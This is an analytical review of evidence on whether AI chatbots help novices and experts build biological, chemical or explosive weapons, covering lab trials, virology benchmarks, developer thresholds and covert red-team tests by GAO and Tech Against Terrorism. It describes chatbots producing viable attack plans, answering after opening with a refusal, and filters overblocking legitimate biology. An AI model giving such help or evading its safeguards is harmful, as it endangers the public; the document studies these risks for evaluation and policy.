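The most obvious objection to both trials is that the models are old. Active Site's volunteers mostly used models from the first half of 2025, although GPT-5 became available to them in early August and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Hong and colleagues accept this objection, calling their result a snapshot and warning against using it to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models by early December 2026, and that November Rodriguez and colleagues still treated one as future work. They found that newer models avoid some of the old mistakes, which is a good reason to expect more uplift. But that finding is based only on the models' advice, and the original trial gives reason not to assume that good advice leads to success in the laboratory.

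Another objection is that the volunteers weren't very good at using AI. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Hong and colleagues agree that more proficient novices might achieve more. They also point out that people who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence that practice wouldn't help, because the trial didn't randomize how much people used AI. People who were having more trouble may have asked more questions. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit from heavier use.

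The tasks had to be harmless stand-ins. Active Site notes that the virus in its trial is generally simpler to make than influenza and can't reproduce by itself. The volunteers also received a ready-made laboratory and materials, and worked on the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish. The 5% and 7% completion rates therefore overstate what beginners could do in a real project. The implications for uplift are less clear, because AI might be of little use for the harder physical work or particularly useful for the planning and organisation that the trial left out. Hong and colleagues make no claim either way and say that their results can't show whether a novice could set up a working laboratory.

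The volunteers' limited time may also have reduced the effect of AI. If AI helps people get further before they fail, some of that progress might turn into finished products after six months. The volunteers were also not allowed to study at home, while an attacker could work on the problem every evening. But the volunteers were paid by the hour and offered a bonus, and they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. Righetti had earlier estimated that only about a third of attackers who put in a month of effort would last for three months, so many real attackers might give up around when the trial ended.

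The volunteers also worked alone, without email, chat or the right to ask questions on a forum. Hong and colleagues chose this to imitate a beginner with no outside help, so the trial does not show how AI would affect a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which had several trained scientists. A chatbot might add less to such a group, because its members could already draw on each other's knowledge, or more, because a trained chemist can recognise a wrong answer about biology sooner than a beginner can. The Los Alamos researchers say that groups need separate trials, but neither team has tested a group.

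*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novice uplift is the wrong thing to measure because help for experts matters more. Hong and colleagues lend this some support because they think experts are better at judging a model's answers and asking the right follow-up questions. But their trial included no experts, so it can't show who benefits most.

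These objections mostly suggest that AI could help a real attacker more than it helped the volunteers, but they don't show how much more. The main exception is the objection about stand-in tasks, because a real project would include obstacles that AI may not help with.

### What trials can tell decision-makers

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, described what he learned from it in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He considers the result informative because it surprised most experts and lowered some people's estimates of the risk, and because the trial measured what novices can do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a later trial finds that AI adds, say, 15 percentage points, policymakers will have a baseline to compare it with.

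Righetti's main practical worry is that trials are too slow to inform release decisions. A company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and the results took another six months to publish. He therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year. Companies would still use quick written tests for each new model, and would use the trial results to judge how far to trust those tests.

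That plan accepts some risk in the months between trials. Righetti thinks this may be tolerable when a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release and misuse is unlikely in the meantime. He says the plan fails for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with two well-known sets of written biology questions, which he prices at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and concludes that money is less of an obstacle than finding capable staff. The trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work. He adds that including another model is simple once the participants are in place. That is true if everybody can use all the models, as in this trial, but then it is impossible to tell from the results which model helped. Testing the models separately would mean dividing the participants into smaller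 groups, and this trial already had too few people to detect a doubling.

Righetti also warns against treating trials as conclusive. They measure a model's ability and its users' skill together, and users may take months to learn what a new model can do. Other developers may build tools that make the model easier to use. He thinks trials may deserve more weight than any other single kind of evidence, but that policymakers should still consider the others. This seems right, particularly for a trial whose main result is compatible with both no effect and a doubling.

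He advises AI companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters for dangerous questions can take months to develop, and using them early lets a company find out how often they block legitimate science. Companies should also decide in advance which results would require them to act. Otherwise, a company that wants to release a model could describe almost any result like Active Site's as "no significant difference", even one in which twice as many people succeeded.

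## Written tests of biological and chemical knowledge

Because laboratory trials are slow, most of the evidence on the models of 2026 comes from written tests, on which they do very well. On a widely used test of practical virology, Anthropic's recent models score about two and a half times as high as expert virologists. How worrying these scores are depends on what the tests measure and on whether a beginner could get the same knowledge from a model and use it.

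### What a high score means

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, which asks about practical virology lab problems. Each question comes with several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they pick out exactly the true ones. A random guesser would get a question with five statements right one time in 32 (0.5⁵, or about 3%). Experts, who could look things up but not use AI, averaged 22%.

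In 2025 Götting and colleagues, who built the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialties. Newer models have since scored well above o3. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a score of 58%.

The test no longer distinguishes the leading models. Mythos 5.1's predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 59%, and another Anthropic model, Opus 5, scored 55%. Their order was reversed on an older version of the testing software, where Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

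A model that can't answer questions about laboratory problems is unlikely to be much help with real ones, so a low score on these tests was reassuring. Leading models now beat the experts, and high scores are harder to interpret. Developers can no longer use these tests to rule out a danger and have had to look for harder tests.

Some of the harder tests ask for a long plan instead of multiple-choice answers. Anthropic uses two such virology tasks and treats any score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI has asked a model to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But each result counts for nearly 5% of the total, so a few lucky predictions could change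 the score a lot.

### Novices with and without AI

All these scores describe a model working by itself. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's knowledge helps a user, by comparing biology novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. The study covered eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

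Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone from task to task. Because each participant worked both ways, differences in ability should largely cancel out. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, to do longer coding and problem-solving tasks with or without AI. The AI users could consult several models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

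The table gives some of the results as average scores. The pathogen and molecular biology tests use the same format as the virology test. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions, and LAB-Bench covers practical research skills.

| Test | Novices with AI | Comparison group | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Novices without AI | 5.1% |
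| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Experts without AI | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Novices without AI | 10.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Experts without AI | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts without AI | 32.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Best model alone | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Best model alone | 60.5% |
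| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Best model alone | 21.1% |
| Long-form virology | 53.4% | Novices without AI | 58.2% |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate overall (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Starting from 5%, the interval corresponds to accuracies of about 12% to 27%. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies would be much wider on an easier test. If the novices had been getting half the questions right without AI, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81%, which is less than double.

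AI made a large difference, but novices who used it still got about five answers in six wrong. Suppose a project depended on five independent decisions, each as hard as one of these questions. At 5% accuracy, a novice would get all five right about once in 3.2 million attempts. At 17%, it would be about once in 7,000, which is more than 450 times as often. These odds are far too low for real projects, which include easier decisions and allow second attempts, but they show that a huge relative improvement can still leave a tiny chance of success.

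Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The study doesn't show how well experts would do with the same models, so it leaves open whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts or just raises both groups' scores.

The best models working alone usually scored higher than the novices who were using them. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the AI tended to do better, which suggests that many participants were overruling good answers. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices beat every model. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. The result may also be due to a few participants finding questions from that exam posted in full online, which led the researchers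 to stop collecting data on it early.

AI didn't help on the long-form virology task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, much of AI's value in the other tests may have come from finding the right material, which a patient person or a good librarian could also do. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

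The study's main weakness is its small number of participants, ten of whom answered the written questions. Some participants had experience testing AI models, so they may have been better at using them than most beginners. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Still, the rise from 5.1% to 27.7% is too large for these problems to explain easily, and scores improved on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

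Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the AI users gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. They inferred this from what people wrote, so the figure would include anyone who had trouble but didn't mention it. It also applies to models from mid-2025, before companies introduced several of their current restrictions.

### Why the laboratory trial found so little

In Active Site's trial with 153 volunteers, AI made no significant difference to how many beginners completed the main laboratory tasks. The trial used models from roughly the same period as those in Zhang and colleagues' study, so better AI can't explain why the written results were so much stronger.

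Practical skill is part of the explanation. In a hypothetical example, AI raises the chance that a beginner has a sound plan from 50% to 90%, and 12% of people with a sound plan manage to carry it out. The overall chance of success rises from 6% to 10.8%. In a trial with 77 people in each group, that would mean about five successes without AI and eight with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. A written test of the plans would find a large effect and a laboratory trial would probably find no significant effect, without either result being wrong.

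A written test also gives the user a complete question that contains the relevant details and that they know has an answer. In a laboratory, beginners have to notice that something is wrong, decide what to ask, and describe what they see. Rodriguez and colleagues found that about half the AI users who attempted one of Active Site's tasks ended up with an unworkable plan.

Misplaced confidence makes this worse. When AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study said they were 100% certain of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time. People without AI were right about 35% of the time. A wrong answer loses one mark on a test, but a mistake in a laboratory may waste a week, and the person may not find out which decision caused it. A novice who wants a high score may do best by deferring to the model, but in the laboratory that can mean following a bad plan to the end.

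The two results' intervals also overlap. The upper end of Active Site's interval is a completion rate 2.62 times as high with AI, while the lower end of Zhang and colleagues' interval, converted from odds to accuracy, is about 2.4 times. The studies measure different things, so the overlap doesn't show that the effects are equal, but the results don't contradict each other.

Zhang and colleagues go too far when they suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge. All their tasks were digital, and they call it an open question whether the gains would carry over to a laboratory. The laboratory trial is better evidence of a beginner's chance of making something. The written results are more relevant to people who have practical skills but lack knowledge in a neighbouring field, because they could act on a correct answer.

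### Agents that run biology software

Until recently, a chatbot could only explain specialised biology software, including AI models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The user had to run the software, and using it well usually took some programming skill and enough knowledge of biology to choose the right tool and judge its output. An AI agent, which can write code and carry out long tasks, can do much of this itself. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent sets up the software, runs it, reads the results and tries again.

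Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, argue that agents are blurring Sandbrink's division between language models, which help novices, and biological design tools, which help experts. Less experienced people can now use specialist tools, and experts can try far more designs. They cite a study in which agents put together a series of such tools by themselves and designed working nanobodies, which are small antibody-related proteins of medical interest.

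Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their largest gap was on a coding task, where people with AI averaged 77.8% and people without it averaged 16.7%. A model can write, test and correct code, so the user has much less to get wrong.

Anthropic has compared its models with specialists on this kind of work. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has given 57 people from the top of the US job market an exercise in analysing biological sequences. Participants had to predict how well sequences would score on an undisclosed measurement, then design new ones that would score highly. They had two to three hours, and the models had a similar limit. Mythos 5.1's average results beat those of at least three-quarters of the people at design and nine-tenths at prediction.

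Anthropic's conclusion that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers" is a little generous. One of the model's eight attempts beat the best human at prediction, but Anthropic doesn't report that its average outperformed the best human on either part. Even so, anyone with access to such a model could get in an afternoon what would otherwise require hiring a well-paid specialist.

The user gets a design in a computer file. Somebody still has to make it, test it, and start over if it fails. Anthropic calls success at the exercise a necessary but insufficient sign of dangerous ability. Whether agents can also do the laboratory work has so far been tested mostly in simulation. Turner describes a Sequitur Research test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. Righetti and colleagues point to early projects in which AI chooses the experiments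 and people do the physical work. Laboratory robots that an agent could control would weaken the main reason to think written tests overstate the danger.

### What developers conclude about their newest models

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons. Both companies treat their leading models as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher.

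Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and to use them. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says the model has this ability. In the detailed section it is more tentative, writing that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" and that it has classified such models conservatively. The classification doesn't contradict Active Site's weak result, because Anthropic has good reason to treat a danger it can't rule out as real, particularly when the model is more than a year newer than those in the trial.

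The higher threshold, CB-2, is met if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 didn't meet it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Three months later, it reached the same decision about Mythos 5.1, with somewhat more explanation. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company had updated this threshold since its previous risk report, so decisions from different dates may not apply the same standard.

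Mythos 5.1 had largely passed the automated tests, so that decision depended heavily on human judgement. Biology experts who worked with the model rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Their median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. They reported that the model rarely had original ideas, presented guesses as facts and was too optimistic until somebody challenged it. People who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, which is a reason to expect trained people to gain more from such models than beginners do, at least on open-ended work.

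Anthropic also ran an exercise in which five teams, each made up of biologists and a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant-disease specialists did slightly better than the three without, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had them. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. They may well be right, but no team tried it without the model, so the exercise doesn't show how much the model helped.

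The November card for Mythos 5.2 reports similar exercises on other research problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blogger's detailed review (Mowshowitz, 2026), quotes the results. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without the model. The teams had 16 hours, or about two working days, so the estimated speedup is more than sevenfold. The plans were impressive, but the graders doubted that they would work and gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

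Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have met the threshold. He suspects that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by intuition, and he isn't convinced that this would give advance warning of a dangerous model. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of the decision on that earlier model, urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger evaluations with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments. The complaint and the requests both seem fair, because a threshold without a number is easy to move, even for a well-meaning company, and ratings from a larger group would depend less on who happened to take part.

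OpenAI's thresholds are called High and Critical, and the contents of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list separate biological tests for each. It rated both versions of GPT-6.2 High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). An outside assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), describes the stronger version as highly capable in biology but with mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change". SecureBio had only 18 days between getting access and delivering its final report.

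### The missing evidence on chemical weapons

Developers give one rating for biological and chemical risk together, but nearly all the published evidence for that rating is about biology. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Mythos Preview has about one page on chemical risk and nine on biological risk. All the automated tests in the Mythos 5.1 card concern biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for the life sciences, lists eight tests under the heading "Biological and Chemical", but judging by their titles, none is about chemical weapons.

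The main chemical evidence in the Mythos 5.1 card is the opinion of three experts, who disagreed. Two thought the model's help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it a score of 0. They may have worked on different problems or had different standards, and three people are too few to show which view is typical.

This gap matters because chemical weapons have killed far more people on record than biological ones. Written advice may also help most with chemical weapons. Danzig, explaining Aum Shinrikyo's record, said that trained chemists can follow a recipe. If so, the weak results from biology laboratories might understate how much AI could help a chemist. On the other hand, controls on materials may limit chemical projects more than lack of knowledge does. No published trial has measured either effect.

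Developers have understandable reasons for publishing little about chemical testing. They concentrate on catastrophes, and a disease that spreads from person to person could kill many more people than a chemical release. A detailed account of which chemical questions a model answers well could also help an attacker. Companies may therefore have better evidence than they publish, but outsiders can't check it, and they learn much less about a model's chemical capability than its biological capability from a rating of "High for biological and chemical capability".

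### Who gets access

Because of these ratings, the companies now give different users different versions of their models. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different restrictions. When Fable 5 came out in June, a weaker model answered questions on some sensitive topics instead. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this affected under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests.

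That 5% was an average over all users, so biologists presumably ran into the filters much more often. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable still refused work with both peaceful and harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that most of the earlier blocks stopped work that Anthropic didn't consider dangerous, which is a drawback of acting on a precautionary rating.

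The same arrangement applies to the current models. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI has a similar "trust-based access" scheme for GPT-Rosalind-6.

These rules change what the test scores mean. Developers usually measure dangerous abilities on versions with few or no safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model knows. The 58% on the virology test therefore describes the help that a vetted user, or someone who got past the filters, might get. A member of the public should get less. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why companies use several layers of protection. An early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused one set of sensitive requests, although its training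 should have made it refuse them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters had been compensating for a weakness in the model.

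## Covert tests of chatbots as attack planners

Most people can use only the public versions of these models, so the help an attacker gets depends partly on how well the safeguards work. In 2026 several organisations tested these safeguards by asking chatbots for the kind of help an attacker might want. Testers sometimes got past them, and people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

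In the best-known of these tests, all four of the most popular chatbots gave a watchdog agency of the US Congress attack plans that the agency considered viable. Whether this proves that AI makes attacks easier depends on whether anyone compared the chatbots with an ordinary web search, whether anyone built anything, and who judged the answers.

### The GAO tests

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to study how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok from that spring. With advice from experts, the investigators chose two scenarios: an improvised explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. Every chatbot produced a detailed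 plan in under 12 hours.

Random assignment decided only which chatbot got which scenario, and GAO's summary of its method mentions no group that planned the same attacks without AI. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran the test once with each chatbot and didn't disclose which one produced which result. All four attempts succeeded, which shows that the problem isn't confined to one company but gives only a rough idea of how often such an attempt would work. If all four chatbots had the same chance of producing a plan, the result would be compatible with any chance from about 40% upwards.

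GAO assessed the plans with help from outside experts. It first determined with them which parts it could safely check, then relied on research, surveillance and interviews. ABC News reports that the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and the grid attacks would have an effect.

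The standard was whether the information was "sufficient to plan and execute an attack". It did not specify who would carry out the attack. A bomb squad commander can judge whether a device would explode if built as described, but it is much harder to judge whether a person with no experience could build it. None of the checks that GAO lists involved building anything. In Active Site's laboratory trial, fewer than half of the AI users who had a workable plan for one task succeeded at it. The proportion could be quite different for explosives, but a sound plan would not be enough there either.

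The plans also contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that site visits showed one plan had roads in the wrong place, and that investigators found an obstacle at another site that would have caused difficulties. Investigators could find these mistakes by visiting the sites, so the mistakes are weak evidence of how reliable the technical advice was.

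### Hours instead of weeks

The online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to comparing the chatbots with web search. According to the summary, the information "wasn't new", but the chatbots put it together in hours "rather than weeks or months". That the information wasn't new counts against the idea that the chatbots gave away secrets. The claim that they saved time is a claim about uplift, and it may well be true, but the summary doesn't describe anyone spending weeks or months on the same task with a search engine.

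Even if the claim is right, the chatbot saves time only on planning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs four weeks to plan and another eight to get materials, build the weapon and prepare to use it. If a chatbot cuts the planning to a day, the project shrinks from twelve weeks to just over eight, a much smaller change than "hours instead of weeks" suggests. Saving nearly a third of the time could still matter, because some people who would have given up in week nine might now finish, and the police would have less time to notice them.

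It is also unclear whether the chatbots would save a real plotter as much time as they saved the investigators. According to FedScoop, Hassan said that a terrorist could log on and leave with a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours, but GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators were professionals with access to experts, and they had nothing to fear if a company noticed them. All four chatbots at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account. This delayed the investigators somewhat, but a real plotter might have taken a suspended account as a reason to stop, or as a sign that the police would soon hear about it.

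According to FedScoop, Walsh said one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and classed about a third of the responses as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, but added that GAO had still got what it wanted.

Both descriptions can be accurate. The company was classifying individual responses, while GAO was judging a finished plan, and the thirds are approximate enough that a few harmful answers would not change them. If a safeguard failed independently on one prompt in a hundred, somebody who sent 300 prompts would have a 95% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A safeguard can therefore look very good when a company counts responses and still be inadequate against somebody with time to send many prompts.

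### How the companies replied

As Mascaro reports them, the four companies' published replies don't deny that the tests happened as GAO describes. Anthropic wrote that it takes the finding seriously but couldn't verify GAO's findings. It didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release, and Google said GAO had tested earlier models.

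Google's point is correct, and FedScoop reports that all four companies say their products have improved since the tests. Anthropic, for example, put new filters on its public model in June. But newer models also have more knowledge and are better at long tasks, so a user who got past the safeguards might get better help than GAO did. The companies' replies don't show which change matters more. Repeating the tests on the current models would at least show whether the safeguards now hold for longer.

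Anthropic's complaint that it couldn't verify the findings is harder to assess. ABC News reports that GAO removed specific results and model information from the published report to prevent misuse, but shared its findings with companies that asked. Those findings may not have been enough for Anthropic to reconstruct what happened. Withholding the details was sensible, but it means that nobody else can check whether "viable" fairly described the plans.

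Anthropic also disputed the comparison between the chatbots. The design can't support a ranking in any case, because each chatbot had one attempt at one scenario. A difference between two chatbots might come from the scenario, the investigator or luck.

According to FedScoop, Anthropic also said that it uses several layers of safeguards because it expects attackers to be able to get past any single one. This is a reasonable approach, but a successful covert test is evidence that all the layers failed in that test. The result would be less worrying if one layer had alerted staff, who could have stepped in before a real attacker acted. A suspended account suggests that this sometimes happens.

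### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

A benchmark can measure refusals much more precisely than four runs can. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, launched one on 1 July. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the benchmark tested 27 leading models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up. The models fully refused 57% of the prompts, and around a third of all responses gave an attacker "usable uplift".

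DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that 32% of responses were usable, but the line under its headline suggests that about a third of chatbots might help terrorists. These claims differ because the usable responses could come from a few chatbots that nearly always help or from many that occasionally do. A terrorist who can switch between chatbots needs only one that helps.

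A response that isn't a refusal can still be useless to an attacker. In these figures, 57% of responses were refusals and 32% were usable, so the other 11% were neither. That is about a quarter of the responses that weren't full refusals (11 out of 43). A test can also overcount refusals. In 15% of responses, the model opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, so someone who looked only at the opening words would have counted 72% refusals instead of 57%.

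Refusal rates varied a lot by weapon. Tech Against Terrorism found that models fully refused about 80% of questions on explosives, but only about a third of those on improvised chemical weapons, knives and acquiring firearms.

This is one of the few published numbers on chatbots and chemical weapons, a subject developers disclose little about in their own reports. Tech Against Terrorism urges developers to extend refusal training "beyond the most recognisable threats", which implies that companies have concentrated on the best-known dangers. That seems plausible, but the chemical questions may also have been harder to tell apart from ordinary questions about safety at home or at work, and models that refused all of those would annoy many harmless people. Companies' strictest chemical filters are presumably meant for weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so a low refusal rate for improvised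 weapons doesn't show that those filters fail.

The pattern also doesn't match where refusals would do the most good. Instructions for explosives were in print long before chatbots existed, and the Oklahoma City bombers used some, so refusing to repeat them may prevent little. An attacker needs no instructions to use a knife, so a model's willingness to discuss knives adds very little to what the attacker can do.

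Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model, ranked safest. Two open models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but the other open models did no worse as a group than closed ones. A ranking based on refusals doesn't measure whether a model's answers are correct or whether its refusals are justified. A small model that answers everything may get much of it wrong, and a chatbot that refused every question, including chemistry homework, would rank first.

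Small differences in the ranking may also be due to chance. If 2,500 is the total number of prompts across all the models, each model received only about 90, and a refusal rate of 57% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

### Was it more than a web search?

Tech Against Terrorism says that the usable responses went "beyond what is easily found by web search". If so, the benchmark would be evidence of uplift as well as of weak safeguards. But in its announcement, the organisation doesn't describe anybody searching the web for the same answers or identify the people or software that scored the responses. The claim also depends on what counts as "easily" found. GAO considered the information in its own tests not new, and the two organisations may have had different ideas of how much searching a terrorist is prepared to do.

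The missing comparison with search could greatly change the result. Suppose a third of responses are usable. If a patient searcher could have found nine in ten of those answers, only about 3% of requests give the user something that a search would not have. If the searcher could have found only half, the figure is about 17%. Both shares are invented, and the published results don't support one over the other.

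Tech Against Terrorism calls its results "a deliberately conservative floor" because it used single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 terrorist uses it has identified. This is convincing for refusals, since GAO got further by persisting and a real attacker could too, but less so for uplift. If the scorers counted an answer as uplift when a search would have found it nearly as quickly, the true figure could be lower than a third, whatever the results would have been for the other 125 uses.

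The benchmark also did not require anyone to build anything, which matters for the argument made by its director, Adam Hadley. He told DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, but that the models change how quickly and easily people can find it. He worries most that chatbots are conversational, and contrasted finding a manual with having "a bomb-making coach".

A coach could be much more useful than a manual, but a test made up of single questions can't measure coaching. The Active Site trial, whose volunteers could keep asking a chatbot for help, did measure it and found no significant benefit. The result might differ for a bomb, which involves different techniques and takes a different amount of time, but the trial does show that a chatbot that gives good answers isn't necessarily a good coach.

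The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, collected 720 responses from ten chatbots. A sample that size gives a far better estimate of how often chatbots refuse than a single run does. But collecting more responses doesn't measure uplift, which requires a comparison with people who attempt the same task without a chatbot.

### The biosecurity experts' transcripts

GAO tested no biological scenario. The best-known covert tests on biology were run by experts who gave their transcripts to the New York Times. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) describes answers in which leading public chatbots gave detailed suggestions for making and spreading dangerous agents. One system wrote several thousand words resembling a laboratory protocol, although experts found technical inaccuracies in it.

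The specialists who asked the questions in these tests knew what to ask and could recognise a dangerous answer. A beginner might not have got the same answers, and probably wouldn't have spotted the inaccuracies. The experts also chose which transcripts to give to a newspaper. These show that such answers occur, but nobody can work out how often without knowing the number of attempts. Alexe doesn't mention any comparison with a web search or any attempt to carry out the suggestions.

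Leading models had already done well on written tests of practical virology. The transcripts show that public chatbots sometimes disclosed the most dangerous parts of that knowledge, which they are supposed to withhold. The developers replied that many of the tests used older models, that newer ones would refuse some of the worst requests, and that the examples don't "meaningfully increase" what an untrained person could do. Experts in the same coverage agreed that chatbots alone don't make complex biological weapons easy to produce.

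The developers' last point, about untrained people, is consistent with the laboratory evidence so far, but it doesn't address the concern about trained people. Alexe thinks the transcripts matter mainly for people who already have some background, because a chatbot can help them connect scattered public information, check whether an idea is feasible and feel more confident about the order of the steps. Biologists who rated Anthropic's recent models also thought the models saved experts time, so a chatbot user with some background seems a more realistic concern than a complete beginner.

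Alexe, a master's student in intelligence and security studies, also asked a popular chatbot about a virus and compared its answers with the scientific literature. The answers were broadly consistent with what was already public and didn't amount to a usable protocol. This was one informal test by somebody who isn't presented as a virologist. But Alexe checked the answers systematically against public sources, a step the larger tests seem to have lacked, and found nothing that a trained reader couldn't have looked up.

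### Refusal versus uplift

A covert test measures whether a chatbot will answer. The answer provides uplift only if it is correct, the user can act on it, and the user would probably not have done as well without it. When a chatbot fails to refuse, it might give a wrong answer, a correct one that was on the first page of search results, or a correct and obscure one to a person with no workshop.

A chatbot that refuses every question about weapons would also get a perfect score on a refusal test, but it might still provide uplift to an attacker by explaining ordinary chemistry or fixing software. Refusals also depend on more than the content of a question. Tech Against Terrorism found compliance rates of 17% and 42% for two versions of requests with identical technical content. The models had the same knowledge in both cases, so the difference can only be in how often they refused to provide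 it.

Researchers on extremism disagree about how much the extra help matters. Rueben Dass, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that would-be attackers can already find information on bombs and 3D-printed guns fairly easily. He expects AI to give them more information faster, but not to make attacks more successful. Yuri Neves of Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats, asked whether a chatbot makes a qualitative difference if it provides only what people could get elsewhere.

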